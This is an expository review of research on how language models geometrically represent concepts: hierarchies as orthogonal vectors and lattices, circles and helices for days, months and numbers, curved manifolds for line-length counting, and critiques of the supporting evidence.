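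Now let m be the vector for "mammal". The difference m − a separates mammals from other animals. Adding a must not favour either group, so

a · (m − a) = 0

The more specific category therefore has the longer vector, by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, if a = (2, 0, 0) and m = (2, 1, 0), then a is at a right angle to m − a, but m is not at a right angle to a − m, since their inner product is −1. Unlike cosine similarity, this relation depends on the order of the two vectors.

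A set of alternatives, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, becomes a polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of its members. If the model can give the members any combination of probabilities, the polytope is a simplex, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four. Three vectors on one line wouldn't work, because moving along the line couldn't raise one member's probability without changing the odds between the other two. The triangle for {mammal, bird, fish} is orthogonal to the vector for animal, their parent category. A whole hierarchy is then a collection of simplices in mutually orthogonal subspaces.

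Park and colleagues tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. They used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the held-out 30%. For most noun categories, the held-out words scored close to the predicted value of 1 and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

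Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but lowered the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only 0.06. The effect on individual reptile and mammal pairs varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1.22, enough to change the odds between two words by a factor of 3.4. The test used the same words that were used to estimate the vectors.

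### Would nonsense pass the same tests?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with categories of random objects and with untrained word vectors, and found similar simplices and right angles. The simplices are easy to explain, since any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a polytope applies just as well to {dog, sandwich, running}. In a reply to the criticism, Park said the contribution was instead vectors that have a length, and the prediction that words gather at the corners of the shape. In practice, the words show some scatter around the corners.

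Right angles between parent and child can also come from set inclusion alone. Suppose six words have orthogonal vectors of length 1. Let the "child" category be dog, sandwich and running, and let the "parent" add France, scientist and diamond. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

parent · child = 3 × (1/6) × (1/3) = 1/6

|parent|² = 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6

so parent · (child − parent) is zero, although the categories are meaningless. Whitening makes all word vectors exactly orthogonal when there are no more words than dimensions. *Intricacies* argues that they will still be nearly orthogonal in a real model. (Its own example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks the equation, but averaging repairs it.)

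Park and colleagues responded with new controls:

| Word vectors | Parent | Words used for each category | Cosine of child − parent with parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | real | all | near 0 |
| real | random category | all | far from 0 |
| shuffled | real | all | near 0 |
| real | real | separate 70% samples | near 0 |
| shuffled | real | separate 70% samples | around −0.2 |

The random parents show that high dimension alone does not produce the result. But they are a weak control, because two orthogonal vectors of equal length always give a cosine of −0.71 here. The separate samples are more informative, because the child's words are no longer an exact subset of the parent's. In an example like the six-word one, with a parent twice the size of the child, the expected cosine is then about −0.24, close to the value for the shuffled vectors. The cosine for real words stays near zero because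 different samples of animal words have much in common.

The word vectors reflect WordNet's categories, but the model may not have any special way of representing hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that statistics about which words appear together can produce the same near-right angles in Gemma 2B, with no mechanism specific to hierarchies.

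*Intricacies* also plotted words for joy and sadness and found them roughly orthogonal, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park objected that the plot never estimated a vector for joy. With that vector, the cosine similarity of sadness and joy was 0.22, and that of sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, so the two emotions don't form the right angle that the theory predicts for a parent and child. Their slight similarity also fits the theory, because both are emotions and share that component. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model from sadness to joy by subtracting a vector.

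Park and colleagues report that the right angles disappear under the ordinary inner product. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) finds that whitening makes word vectors agree less well with human ratings of the same words. Without whitening, the overlaps between feature directions had a correlation of 0.76 with the associations in people's ratings, so whitening removes some information about meaning.

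The pattern may not extend far beyond word vectors either. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied a version of Park and colleagues' method to activations for texts about mathematical structures. In two models, the cosine that the pattern predicts to be zero was −0.67 to −0.68 for 120 pairs of a concept and its ancestor, compared with −0.70 for unrelated concepts. The vectors gave almost no information about which concept in a pair contained the other.

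### Categories as lists of attributes

Park and colleagues define a category by the words that belong to it. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, adds the attributes that its members share, an idea from a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis. A small table in the style of Xiong's illustration shows how this works:

| Animal | Flies | Hunts | Swims |
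|---|---|---|---|
| dove | yes | no | no |
| eagle | yes | yes | no |
| wolf | no | yes | no |
| snake | no | yes | yes |
| frog | no | no | yes |

A formal concept pairs a set of animals with a set of attributes. The animals must be exactly those that have all the attributes, and the attributes must be exactly those that all the animals share. Eagle, wolf and snake form a concept with "hunts". Eagle and wolf alone don't, because hunting is the only attribute they share and the snake hunts too. The table has seven concepts, from the set of all five animals, which share no attribute, down to the empty set of animals.

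These concepts form a lattice, so any two have a meet and a join. The meet is the largest concept contained in both. For example, the meet of "flies" and "hunts" is the eagle. The join is the smallest concept that contains both.

In a network, each attribute would have its own direction and threshold, which define a half-space, and a concept with several attributes would be the region where their half-spaces overlap. Adding an attribute can only shrink this region, so a more specific concept's region lies inside the more general concept's, and not the reverse. This doesn't require right angles between the directions or a measure of distance.

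Xiong proves that thresholds on a set of directions always produce a lattice. This doesn't support the hypothesis, because any yes-or-no table, even a random one, produces a lattice. The evidence has to come from how well the thresholds recover the right table.

To test this, Xiong took five groups of terms from WordNet and had GPT-4o choose attributes and decide which terms had them. Xiong then estimated a direction and threshold for each attribute from the activations of other language models. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are F1 scores in per cent. The baseline uses simple averages of activations.

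| Terms | Attributes | Attributes, baseline | Hierarchy | Hierarchy, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Random directions scored 45 to 50% on attributes, so the half-spaces clearly capture some information about them. But the attribute scores measure agreement with another language model's outputs. The hierarchy scores are better evidence because people built WordNet's hierarchy. On those scores, the method usually beat the baseline. One exception was plants in Mistral-7B, where the method scored 57.1% and the baseline 60.5%.

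With scores around 80%, the lattice could also easily be wrong, because a single wrong entry can change the hierarchy. If the animal table wrongly listed the dove as hunting, everything in it that flies would also hunt, and "flies" would become a subcategory of "hunts".

Meet corresponds to AND, but join doesn't correspond to OR. The join of eagle and snake is the set of all hunters, so it includes the wolf, which is neither. Xiong defines the join as the union of two regions and suggests approximating it with a larger convex region, but the union and its approximation can be very different. Suppose the horizontal axis represents flying and the vertical axis swimming, with both thresholds at zero. The point (1, −3) is in the flying region and (−3, 1) is in the swimming region, but their midpoint (−1, −1) is in neither. The union is therefore not convex, so it can't be an intersection of half-spaces.

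Negation has a similar problem. "Does not hunt" is the opposite half-space. "Not both flying and hunting" covers everything that lacks at least one of the two attributes, which is again a union of two half-spaces. The lattice has no concept for dove and frog, the two non-hunters, unless someone adds "does not hunt" to the table as a separate attribute.

Xiong's score for the meet also seems to be reversed. It gives each attribute the smaller of the two concepts' values, but something that belongs to both concepts must have all the attributes of each. For example, if "flies" is (1, 0, 0) and "hunts" is (0, 1, 0), then an eagle, which does both, is (1, 1, 0). Taking the larger values gives that result, while taking the smaller ones gives (0, 0, 0). On average, the method ranked correct meets and joins higher than both baselines did, but the examples look more like lists of related words than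 intersections. For the meet of "dog" and "wolf", it returned "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", none of which is a wolf.

### From child to parent

A model might also represent a hierarchy through a map that takes each item to its category. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "Tokyo is part of" and approximated the step from the activation for Tokyo to a later layer's activation for Japan by

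parent ≈ W · child + b

Sakata and colleagues estimated W by measuring how small changes to the child's activation affect the parent's, and averaging over many examples. An approximate inverse of W turns each parent into a direction among the activations of its children, such as "part of Japan". They estimated the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations the model already got right.

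In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction with the largest inner product belonged to the right parent in 75% of cases, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, compared with 55% for directions from a support vector machine. To test whether the model uses these directions, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the right parent's direction and added another's. The new parent became more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right parent of an organism 80% of the time, but steering worked only 12% of the time.

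There doesn't seem to be one universal "is a kind of" map. A single map for all domains and levels still found the right parent in 66% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, but the success rate for steering fell to 36%. Directions that worked for one domain often failed to steer another.

Inclusion is also transitive, so if Tokyo were in France, it would have to be in Europe. Sakata and colleagues changed only an item's direct parent and then asked the model about the higher levels. When they changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also moved it from Western Asia to Northern Africa and from Asia to Africa. For places whose country, region and continent should all have changed, the success rates were 30% for country, 56% for region and 63% for continent. When the region and continent should have stayed the same, they did in 85% of cases.

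The continent changed about twice as often as the country, so the model isn't deriving the continent from the country. A simpler explanation is that the direction for Morocco includes a component for Africa, much as Park and colleagues' vector for "mammal" includes the one for "animal". Each item in the data has only one parent, so the data can't be used to test structures like Xiong's meet, in which an eagle is both a bird and a predator.

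### Geometries designed for logic

Training a language model to predict words shapes its activations, and any logical structure in them is a by-product. Other researchers have started with the logical structure and chosen a geometry to represent it.

In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for quantum mechanics in which each statement is a subspace. AND is the intersection of two subspaces, OR is everything that can be reached by adding their vectors, and NOT is the set of all vectors orthogonal to a subspace. In 2003 Dominic Widdows applied this NOT to search engines. To search for "suit" but not in the legal sense, one subtracts the part of its vector that lies along "lawsuit":

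a NOT b = a − ((a · b) / |b|²) b

The new query also avoids words related to "lawsuit", which a filter for the word itself would miss. Negating a statement in a language model is a different operation, because it reverses a component for truth instead of removing it.

Subspaces break the distributive law, by which "D and (H or V)" means the same as "(D and H) or (D and V)". Let H, V and D be the horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines through the origin of a plane:

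D AND (H OR V) = D AND the whole plane = D

(D AND H) OR (D AND V) = {0} OR {0} = {0}

A point on the diagonal satisfies "H or V" without satisfying either one. The law does hold if every subspace is spanned by axes from one orthogonal set, so logic with subspaces depends on right angles. Half-spaces obey the ordinary laws of sets at any angle.

Box embeddings give each category a range of values in every dimension. Suppose there are two dimensions, and "mammal" covers 0 to 4 in both, while "dog" covers 1 to 2 in the first and 1 to 3 in the second. The dog box then lies inside the mammal box and fills an eighth of it. We can read this overlap as probabilities: a dog is certainly a mammal, and a mammal has a one-in-eight chance of being a dog. AND is easy to represent because the overlap of two boxes is also a box, but NOT is harder because the space outside a box isn't one.

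Cones can represent NOT better, since everything outside one sector of a plane is another sector. ConE, a 2021 system for answering questions from databases of facts, represents a concept as one sector in each of many planes and negates it by replacing each sector with the rest of its plane. This isn't full logical negation, because an item inside the sector in one plane and outside it in another belongs to neither the concept nor its negation.

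Hyperbolic space suits hierarchies for a different reason. It has far more room away from the centre than flat space does. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 in a flat plane and about 69,000 in a standard hyperbolic one. The number of branches in a tree grows similarly with depth, so a hierarchy can fit with its root near the centre and its leaves far out. Maximillian Nickel and Douwe Kiela used this property in 2017 to embed WordNet's nouns. Park and colleagues considered this work when they studied language models, but found no connection to hyperbolic geometry.

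Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2025), in *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models*, combined hyperbolic space with spheres to check syllogisms, arguments with two premises about three categories. "All Greeks are human" means that the Greek sphere is inside the human one, so the distance d between their centres plus the Greek radius is at most the human radius. If all humans are mortal as well, then

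d(G, M) + r_G ≤ d(G, H) + r_G + d(H, M) ≤ r_H + d(H, M) ≤ r_M

and the Greek sphere must be inside the mortal one. The program tries to arrange three spheres so that the premises are true and the conclusion false. If it can't, the argument is valid. It classified all 256 forms of syllogism correctly, 24 of them as valid, in each of nine settings from 2 to 3,000 dimensions.

Dong and colleagues built the rules for containment and overlap into the program, so it needs no training data. Its perfect score shows that spheres can represent this kind of logic, but isn't evidence that language models use them. Spheres also depend on a particular measure of distance, since stretching the space in one direction would turn them into ellipsoids.

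### Are natural concepts convex?

Half-spaces, their overlaps, boxes and spheres are all convex. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that natural properties correspond to convex regions, so that anything between two shades of red is also red. This would make concepts easier to learn, because a learner who has seen a few examples could infer that everything between them belongs to the same concept. If each concept has a typical example and everything belongs to the concept with the nearest example, the regions are Voronoi cells, which are convex.

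*The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes the theory as placing typical cases near the centre of a region and using distance to represent similarity. This is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' ideal, in which every animal is equally an animal. Xiong's half-spaces allow for degrees of membership, but they extend indefinitely beyond a threshold, so they have no centre where typical cases could lie.

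In 2023 Lenka Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in networks for images, sound, text and other data. One measure is how much of the straight line between two examples of a class the network assigns to that class. Another uses the shortest path through neighbouring examples, which allows for curved arrangements. They found approximate convexity in all of these kinds of network. Convexity generally increased when they trained a network further on a specific task, and the network tended to learn a class better if it was more convex before that training.

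High convexity is unsurprising in the last layer, because the output layer divides that layer's space into convex regions. It is more informative in earlier layers, where the network's design doesn't guarantee it. Invertible affine maps preserve Euclidean convexity, but they can change which points are nearest neighbours, which graph convexity depends on.

Whether a concept is convex also depends on which dimensions the space has. The odd numbers aren't convex on a line ordered by size, but adding parity as a separate dimension makes them convex.

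## When do concepts lie on curves instead of single directions?

A direction suits a feature that runs from less to more, but the days of the week come back to where they started. If they lay along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle, every day can be next to both of its neighbours. If Monday is n = 0, Tuesday n = 1 and so on, the positions are

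(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this for days of the week and months in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

### When a plane counts as one feature

A circle could also be described as two features, one for each coordinate, so Engels and colleagues define when a feature with several dimensions is a single unit. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds that each have their own direction would never occur together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. The circle of days is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other, and because most days need both coordinates.

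A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct every point on a circle from two directions, but both would be active for most days, so the sparsity penalty favours a larger number of similar directions spread around the circle. Engels and colleagues grouped an autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity and reconstructed GPT-2's activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups, they found ordered circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a score for irreducibility. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples, so it is unclear how common such features are.

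To test whether models use their circles for days and months, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues then moved the activation at the word for the day to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Positions between the days are also meaningful, since "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday"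 did.

### A number code that contains parity

Numbers don't repeat, but their last digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and found strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because we write numbers in base 10, and a straight line for overall size. Apart from a constant, their approximation is

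activation(n) ≈ C · [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)]

where C is a matrix fitted to the data. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line.

Each number has an angle on each circle:

| Number | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | cos(πn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2° | 72° | 144° | 0° | 1 |
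| 3 | 10.8° | 108° | 216° | 180° | −1 |
| 8 | 28.8° | 288° | 216° | 0° | 1 |
| 11 | 39.6° | 36° | 72° | 180° | −1 |

The circle with period 2 reduces to two points, because sin(πn) is zero for every whole number n, while cos(πn) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Parity is therefore a single direction inside a code that otherwise varies smoothly with n, and it separates neighbours such as 2 and 3.

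The other circles can't replace this component. Odd and even digits alternate around the period-10 circle, so a straight line, which cuts a circle into at most two arcs, can't separate them. Adding the period-5 circle isn't enough, because any weighted sum of the two circles' coordinates, plus a constant, changes sign at most four times in a full turn around the period-10 circle, whereas parity changes ten times.

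Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it an addition problem with a wrong first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. This raised the logit of the right sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

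The helix did worse than a general-purpose approximation on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has further structure. On a parity question, the helix scored 1.11, the real activation 0.98 and the polynomial 0.88. A polynomial of that size can't alternate between odd and even across a hundred numbers, so this test is weak evidence that GPT-J uses the period-2 component.

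### Adding by turning

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. For 3 + 8, the period-10 angles are 108° and 288°, which add up to 396°. That is a full turn plus 36°, the angle for a last digit of 1. The other columns of the table work the same way, and all the columns together give 11. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained to add in cycles. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into logits.

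Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

At period 2 the sines vanish, which leaves

cos(π(a + b)) = cos(πa) × cos(πb)

The same product makes XOR readable, since a sum is odd if and only if exactly one of the two numbers is odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step at which GPT-J combines the angles, so their evidence shows the inputs and outputs of the multiplication but not the multiplication itself.

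Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that 28 of the feedforward neurons in layer 18, about 0.2%, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons form separate groups for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in this model passes one weighted sum of the activation through a smooth function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so it could form such products.

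Two of the neurons handle parity. One responds when an even and an odd number are added, the other only when both are even, and they push the activation in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This suggests why a model would use several periods when a single circle with period 100 could tell all the numbers below 100 apart. On circles of radius 1, neighbouring numbers are only 0.06 apart at period 100, compared with 0.62 at period 10 and 2 at period 2. (In GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger, which offsets part of this difference.)

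### Months without the month circle

To work out "six months after August", Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than turning halfway around a circle of months. Feucht and colleagues found the month circle at the word "August". At the end of the prompt, where the model combines the two inputs in layer 18, they found no reliable circle until layers 22 to 25. The addition and conversion happen in between.

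When Feucht and colleagues copied part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from questions about months into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the copied activations produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sums to months. Even for questions the model had answered wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activation gave the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time.

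Engels and colleagues called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their interventions show that the model uses the position on the circle to identify which day or month the question is about, but they don't show that it calculates by moving around the circle. The later result covers only one model and only questions that require counting forwards.

### Why text produces circles

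Modell and colleagues' distance theorem starts from assumptions about similarity, whereas Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape of the curve from how often words occur near each other. They start from word vectors whose inner products approximate

M(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together. M is positive if this happens more often than chance.

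Suppose M depends only on how far apart two words are in the year. For the four seasons, M might be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average, 0.5, leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These are the inner products of four points a quarter turn apart on a circle of radius 0.71. The season vectors must therefore have the same arrangement, apart from a rotation or reflection, even if the text never describes the year as a cycle.

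With more words, the vectors also contain faster waves. If M falls off exponentially with distance, the wave that completes k cycles per year has an amplitude of about

a_k = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²))

where σ sets how slowly M falls off. For σ = 1, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The slowest wave dominates and gives the circle, while the others add ripples to it in further dimensions. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve with similar ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models, though their proofs cover only the word vectors.

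They also deleted from the Wikipedia statistics every co-occurrence of one month with another. The months (excluding "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order, because seasonal words carry the same information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the numbers "one" to "seventeen" were not.

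This theory doesn't by itself explain the strong period-2 component in number representations. If similarity simply faded with distance, that component, cos(πn), would be the weakest, because it is the fastest wave possible on the whole numbers. Something else must strengthen it, and decimal notation is the obvious candidate.

### From a curve to a yes-or-no decision

Many documents limit line length, so a language model continuing one has to predict where each line will break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line.

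Haiku's average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters in the line so far form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe can still explain 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a probe's success doesn't show that a concept lies along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count, using only these six dimensions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features in open models that each respond to a limited range of positions, as Haiku's do.

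Representing a count along a single direction would have two disadvantages. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray, either neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart or the largest activations would be enormous, and transformers regularly rescale activations in a way that removes differences in length. It would also be hard to compare the count with the width of the line of text. Attention compares vectors by their inner product, which for two numbers stored along the same direction is just the product of the numbers. This keeps growing as either number increases, so it has no peak where they match.

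When character counts lie on a curve, an attention head can rotate them so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The inner product is then highest shortly before the line is full. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width directions never exceeded about 0.25, but after one head's transformation it came close to 1 for the matching pairs. That head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads whose responses peak at different distances from the end of the line.

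Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Whether the word fits depends only on which number is larger, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't, even though the counts lie on curves. A classifier that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

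### Three claims about curved features

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a feature is not one-dimensional, that it is not linear, and that a linear probe can't decode it. The examples so far support the first claim much better than the other two.

| Representation | Dimensions | What a linear probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Days on a circle | 2 | any single day, or any run of consecutive days |
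| Character count | about 6 | the count, almost perfectly |
| Last digit on the period-10 circle | 2 | any run of consecutive digits, but not parity |
| Period-2 component of a number | 1 | parity |

All four lie within linear subspaces, so they fit the broader version of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues make the same point about their circles, which they call linear because a plane contains them, and nonlinear only in the sense that the plane has two dimensions instead of one.

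A curve can make decoding easier. Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe can recover a position by adding up the waves that represent it, just as a sum of sines can approximate a straight line. The error shrinks as the probe uses more waves.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) comes closest to giving evidence against linearity itself. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, until its predictions for the next number followed the same distribution. As the mean changed from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a curve. Linear probes identified which of nine means a list had with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, but a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means failed on pairs further along the curve.

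Sarfati and colleagues conclude that purely linear representations are often inadequate. The local probes show only that one direction isn't enough. The stronger evidence is that they could not reconstruct the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding a curve for each. This contradicts the idea that mean and spread are separate features whose contributions add up. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could still treat them as one feature with several dimensions, but that would make the hypothesis harder to refute.

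### Does the curve belong to the concept?

A probe may also find a curve that represents something else. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a curve for the last digit might be a by-product of one for 21. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. For each quantity, they removed the directions for a list of related quantities and fitted the shape again. They counted the shape as the quantity's own only if the removal strengthened the evidence for it over a smooth curve with no repeating part.

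Without preprocessing of the activations, 89% of the cases they examined were decodable, but only 19% of the 1,330 shapes they tested this way belonged to the quantity in question. Just 46 passed every test, including one for whether the shape affects the answer. This low count reflects the strictness of the tests as much as the models. For example, the digits of an answer are determined by other quantities on the list, so they were unlikely to pass, and none did. Shapes that belonged to their quantity were about as likely to affect the answer (41%) as shapes that didn't (42%).

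The best-fitting shapes were mostly ribbons (helices whose radius changes with the number) and tori (which combine two circles). Kumar and colleagues see this as a refinement of the helix. They took all their activations from the equals sign, so we can't infer from the result which shape a number has at its own token. Removing only the directions the shape occupies, at most five, reduced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. Removing all the directions the probe had found reduced it by 12.6 points, so the shapes account for much of the effect but not all of it.

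### Steering along the curve

If the activations for a concept lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B by moving from the average activation for one answer to that for another in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Straight paths made the probability jump between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single answer. They also searched for activations that would make the output change in the natural order, and the activations they found traced the curve.

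A flat circle alone wouldn't explain the jumps, because the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order. At its midpoint, however, the line is only 0.22 radii from the centre, where the signal is weaker. The jumps therefore suggest either that the curve bends through further dimensions, as it would with Karkada and colleagues' ripples, or that later layers respond unpredictably to the weak signal near the centre. The experiment also used layer 28, well after the layer in which Feucht and colleagues located the addition. It shows how to control the answer smoothly, but not that the model finds the answer by moving along the curve.

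Sarfati and colleagues found a similar side effect with their lists of numbers. They steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700, with a target spread of 100. Steering along the straight path made the spread much too large by the time the mean reached 500, whereas steering along the curve kept it close to the target. Steering with a smoothly changing combination of probe directions kept the spread stable only for means between about 300 and 500.

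In Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison, the straight and curved routes begin and end at the same activations, so the choice between them matters only for changes that stop partway. A straight step is enough to turn Monday all the way into Thursday. It should also be enough to turn odd into even, since there is no intermediate value for a curve to pass through.

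## Does a yes-or-no task distort the geometry of numbers?

A question about parity has opposite answers for 2 and 3, although their activations may start out close together. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model can only separate them by deforming the whole arrangement of numbers. They say that a logical task "tears" the two classes apart, and that this "topological distortion" is an unavoidable consequence of discrete logic.

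### What a question adds to a number

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, the numbers 1 to 200 as digits and as English words, in five kinds of prompt. The baseline was an identity task, which involved no classification. Three other kinds asked about the number's magnitude (whether it was above 100), parity and primality, respectively. The fifth applied social pressure, such as "The professor believes this number is even". The researchers kept only numbers that the model could classify correctly.

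They took the activations from the end of the network, just before the last normalisation and the output layer. Write xᵢ for the baseline activation of number i and xᵢ′ for its activation under another prompt. The analysis then has three steps:

1. Subtract the baseline: Δᵢ = xᵢ′ − xᵢ.
2. Subtract the average change across all numbers: vᵢ = Δᵢ − mean(Δ).
3. Remove the part of vᵢ that lies along xᵢ, and rescale the rest to length 1. Call the result uᵢ.

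The inner product uᵢ · uⱼ is positive if the prompt moves two numbers in similar directions relative to the average, and negative if it moves them in opposing directions. Zhang and colleagues call a negative value "specific divergence". They also measured x̂ᵢ · uⱼ, where x̂ᵢ is xᵢ rescaled to length 1, and called this "topological preservation".

| Prompt | uᵢ · uⱼ, same class | uᵢ · uⱼ, different classes | x̂ᵢ · uⱼ, same class | x̂ᵢ · uⱼ, different classes |
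|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.64 | −0.20 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Parity | 0.58 | −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Primality | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Social pressure | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

They repeated the measurement at every layer. For parity and primality, the two classes hardly differed until the middle layers. Their similarity then fell below zero, reached its minimum at layer 24 for parity and layer 21 for primality, and rose back towards zero near the output. Magnitude began to separate before layer 10 and reached its minimum at layer 19. Under social pressure, the similarity between classes never became negative.

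### Opposing directions from a plain linear feature

The second step would produce negative values from almost any difference between the classes, so they are not good evidence of two opposing forces. Suppose the parity prompt adds (10, 1) to every even number and (10, −1) to every odd one. These vectors are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If there are as many even numbers as odd ones, the average change is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. In general, if the prompt adds e to even numbers and o to odd ones, centring leaves (e − o)/2 and −(e − o)/2, which point in opposite directions however similar e and o were.

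Such a change alters distances but keeps straight lines straight. In the earlier arrangement, each even number n lies at (n, 0.5) and each odd number at (n, −0.5). If the vertical axis is stretched fivefold, the distance from 2 to 3 grows from 1.4 to 5.1, while the distance from 2 to 4 stays at 2. The three steps give a similarity of 0.99 for 2 and 4 and −0.92 for 2 and 3. The map is affine, but it isn't an isometry, because it stretches one axis.

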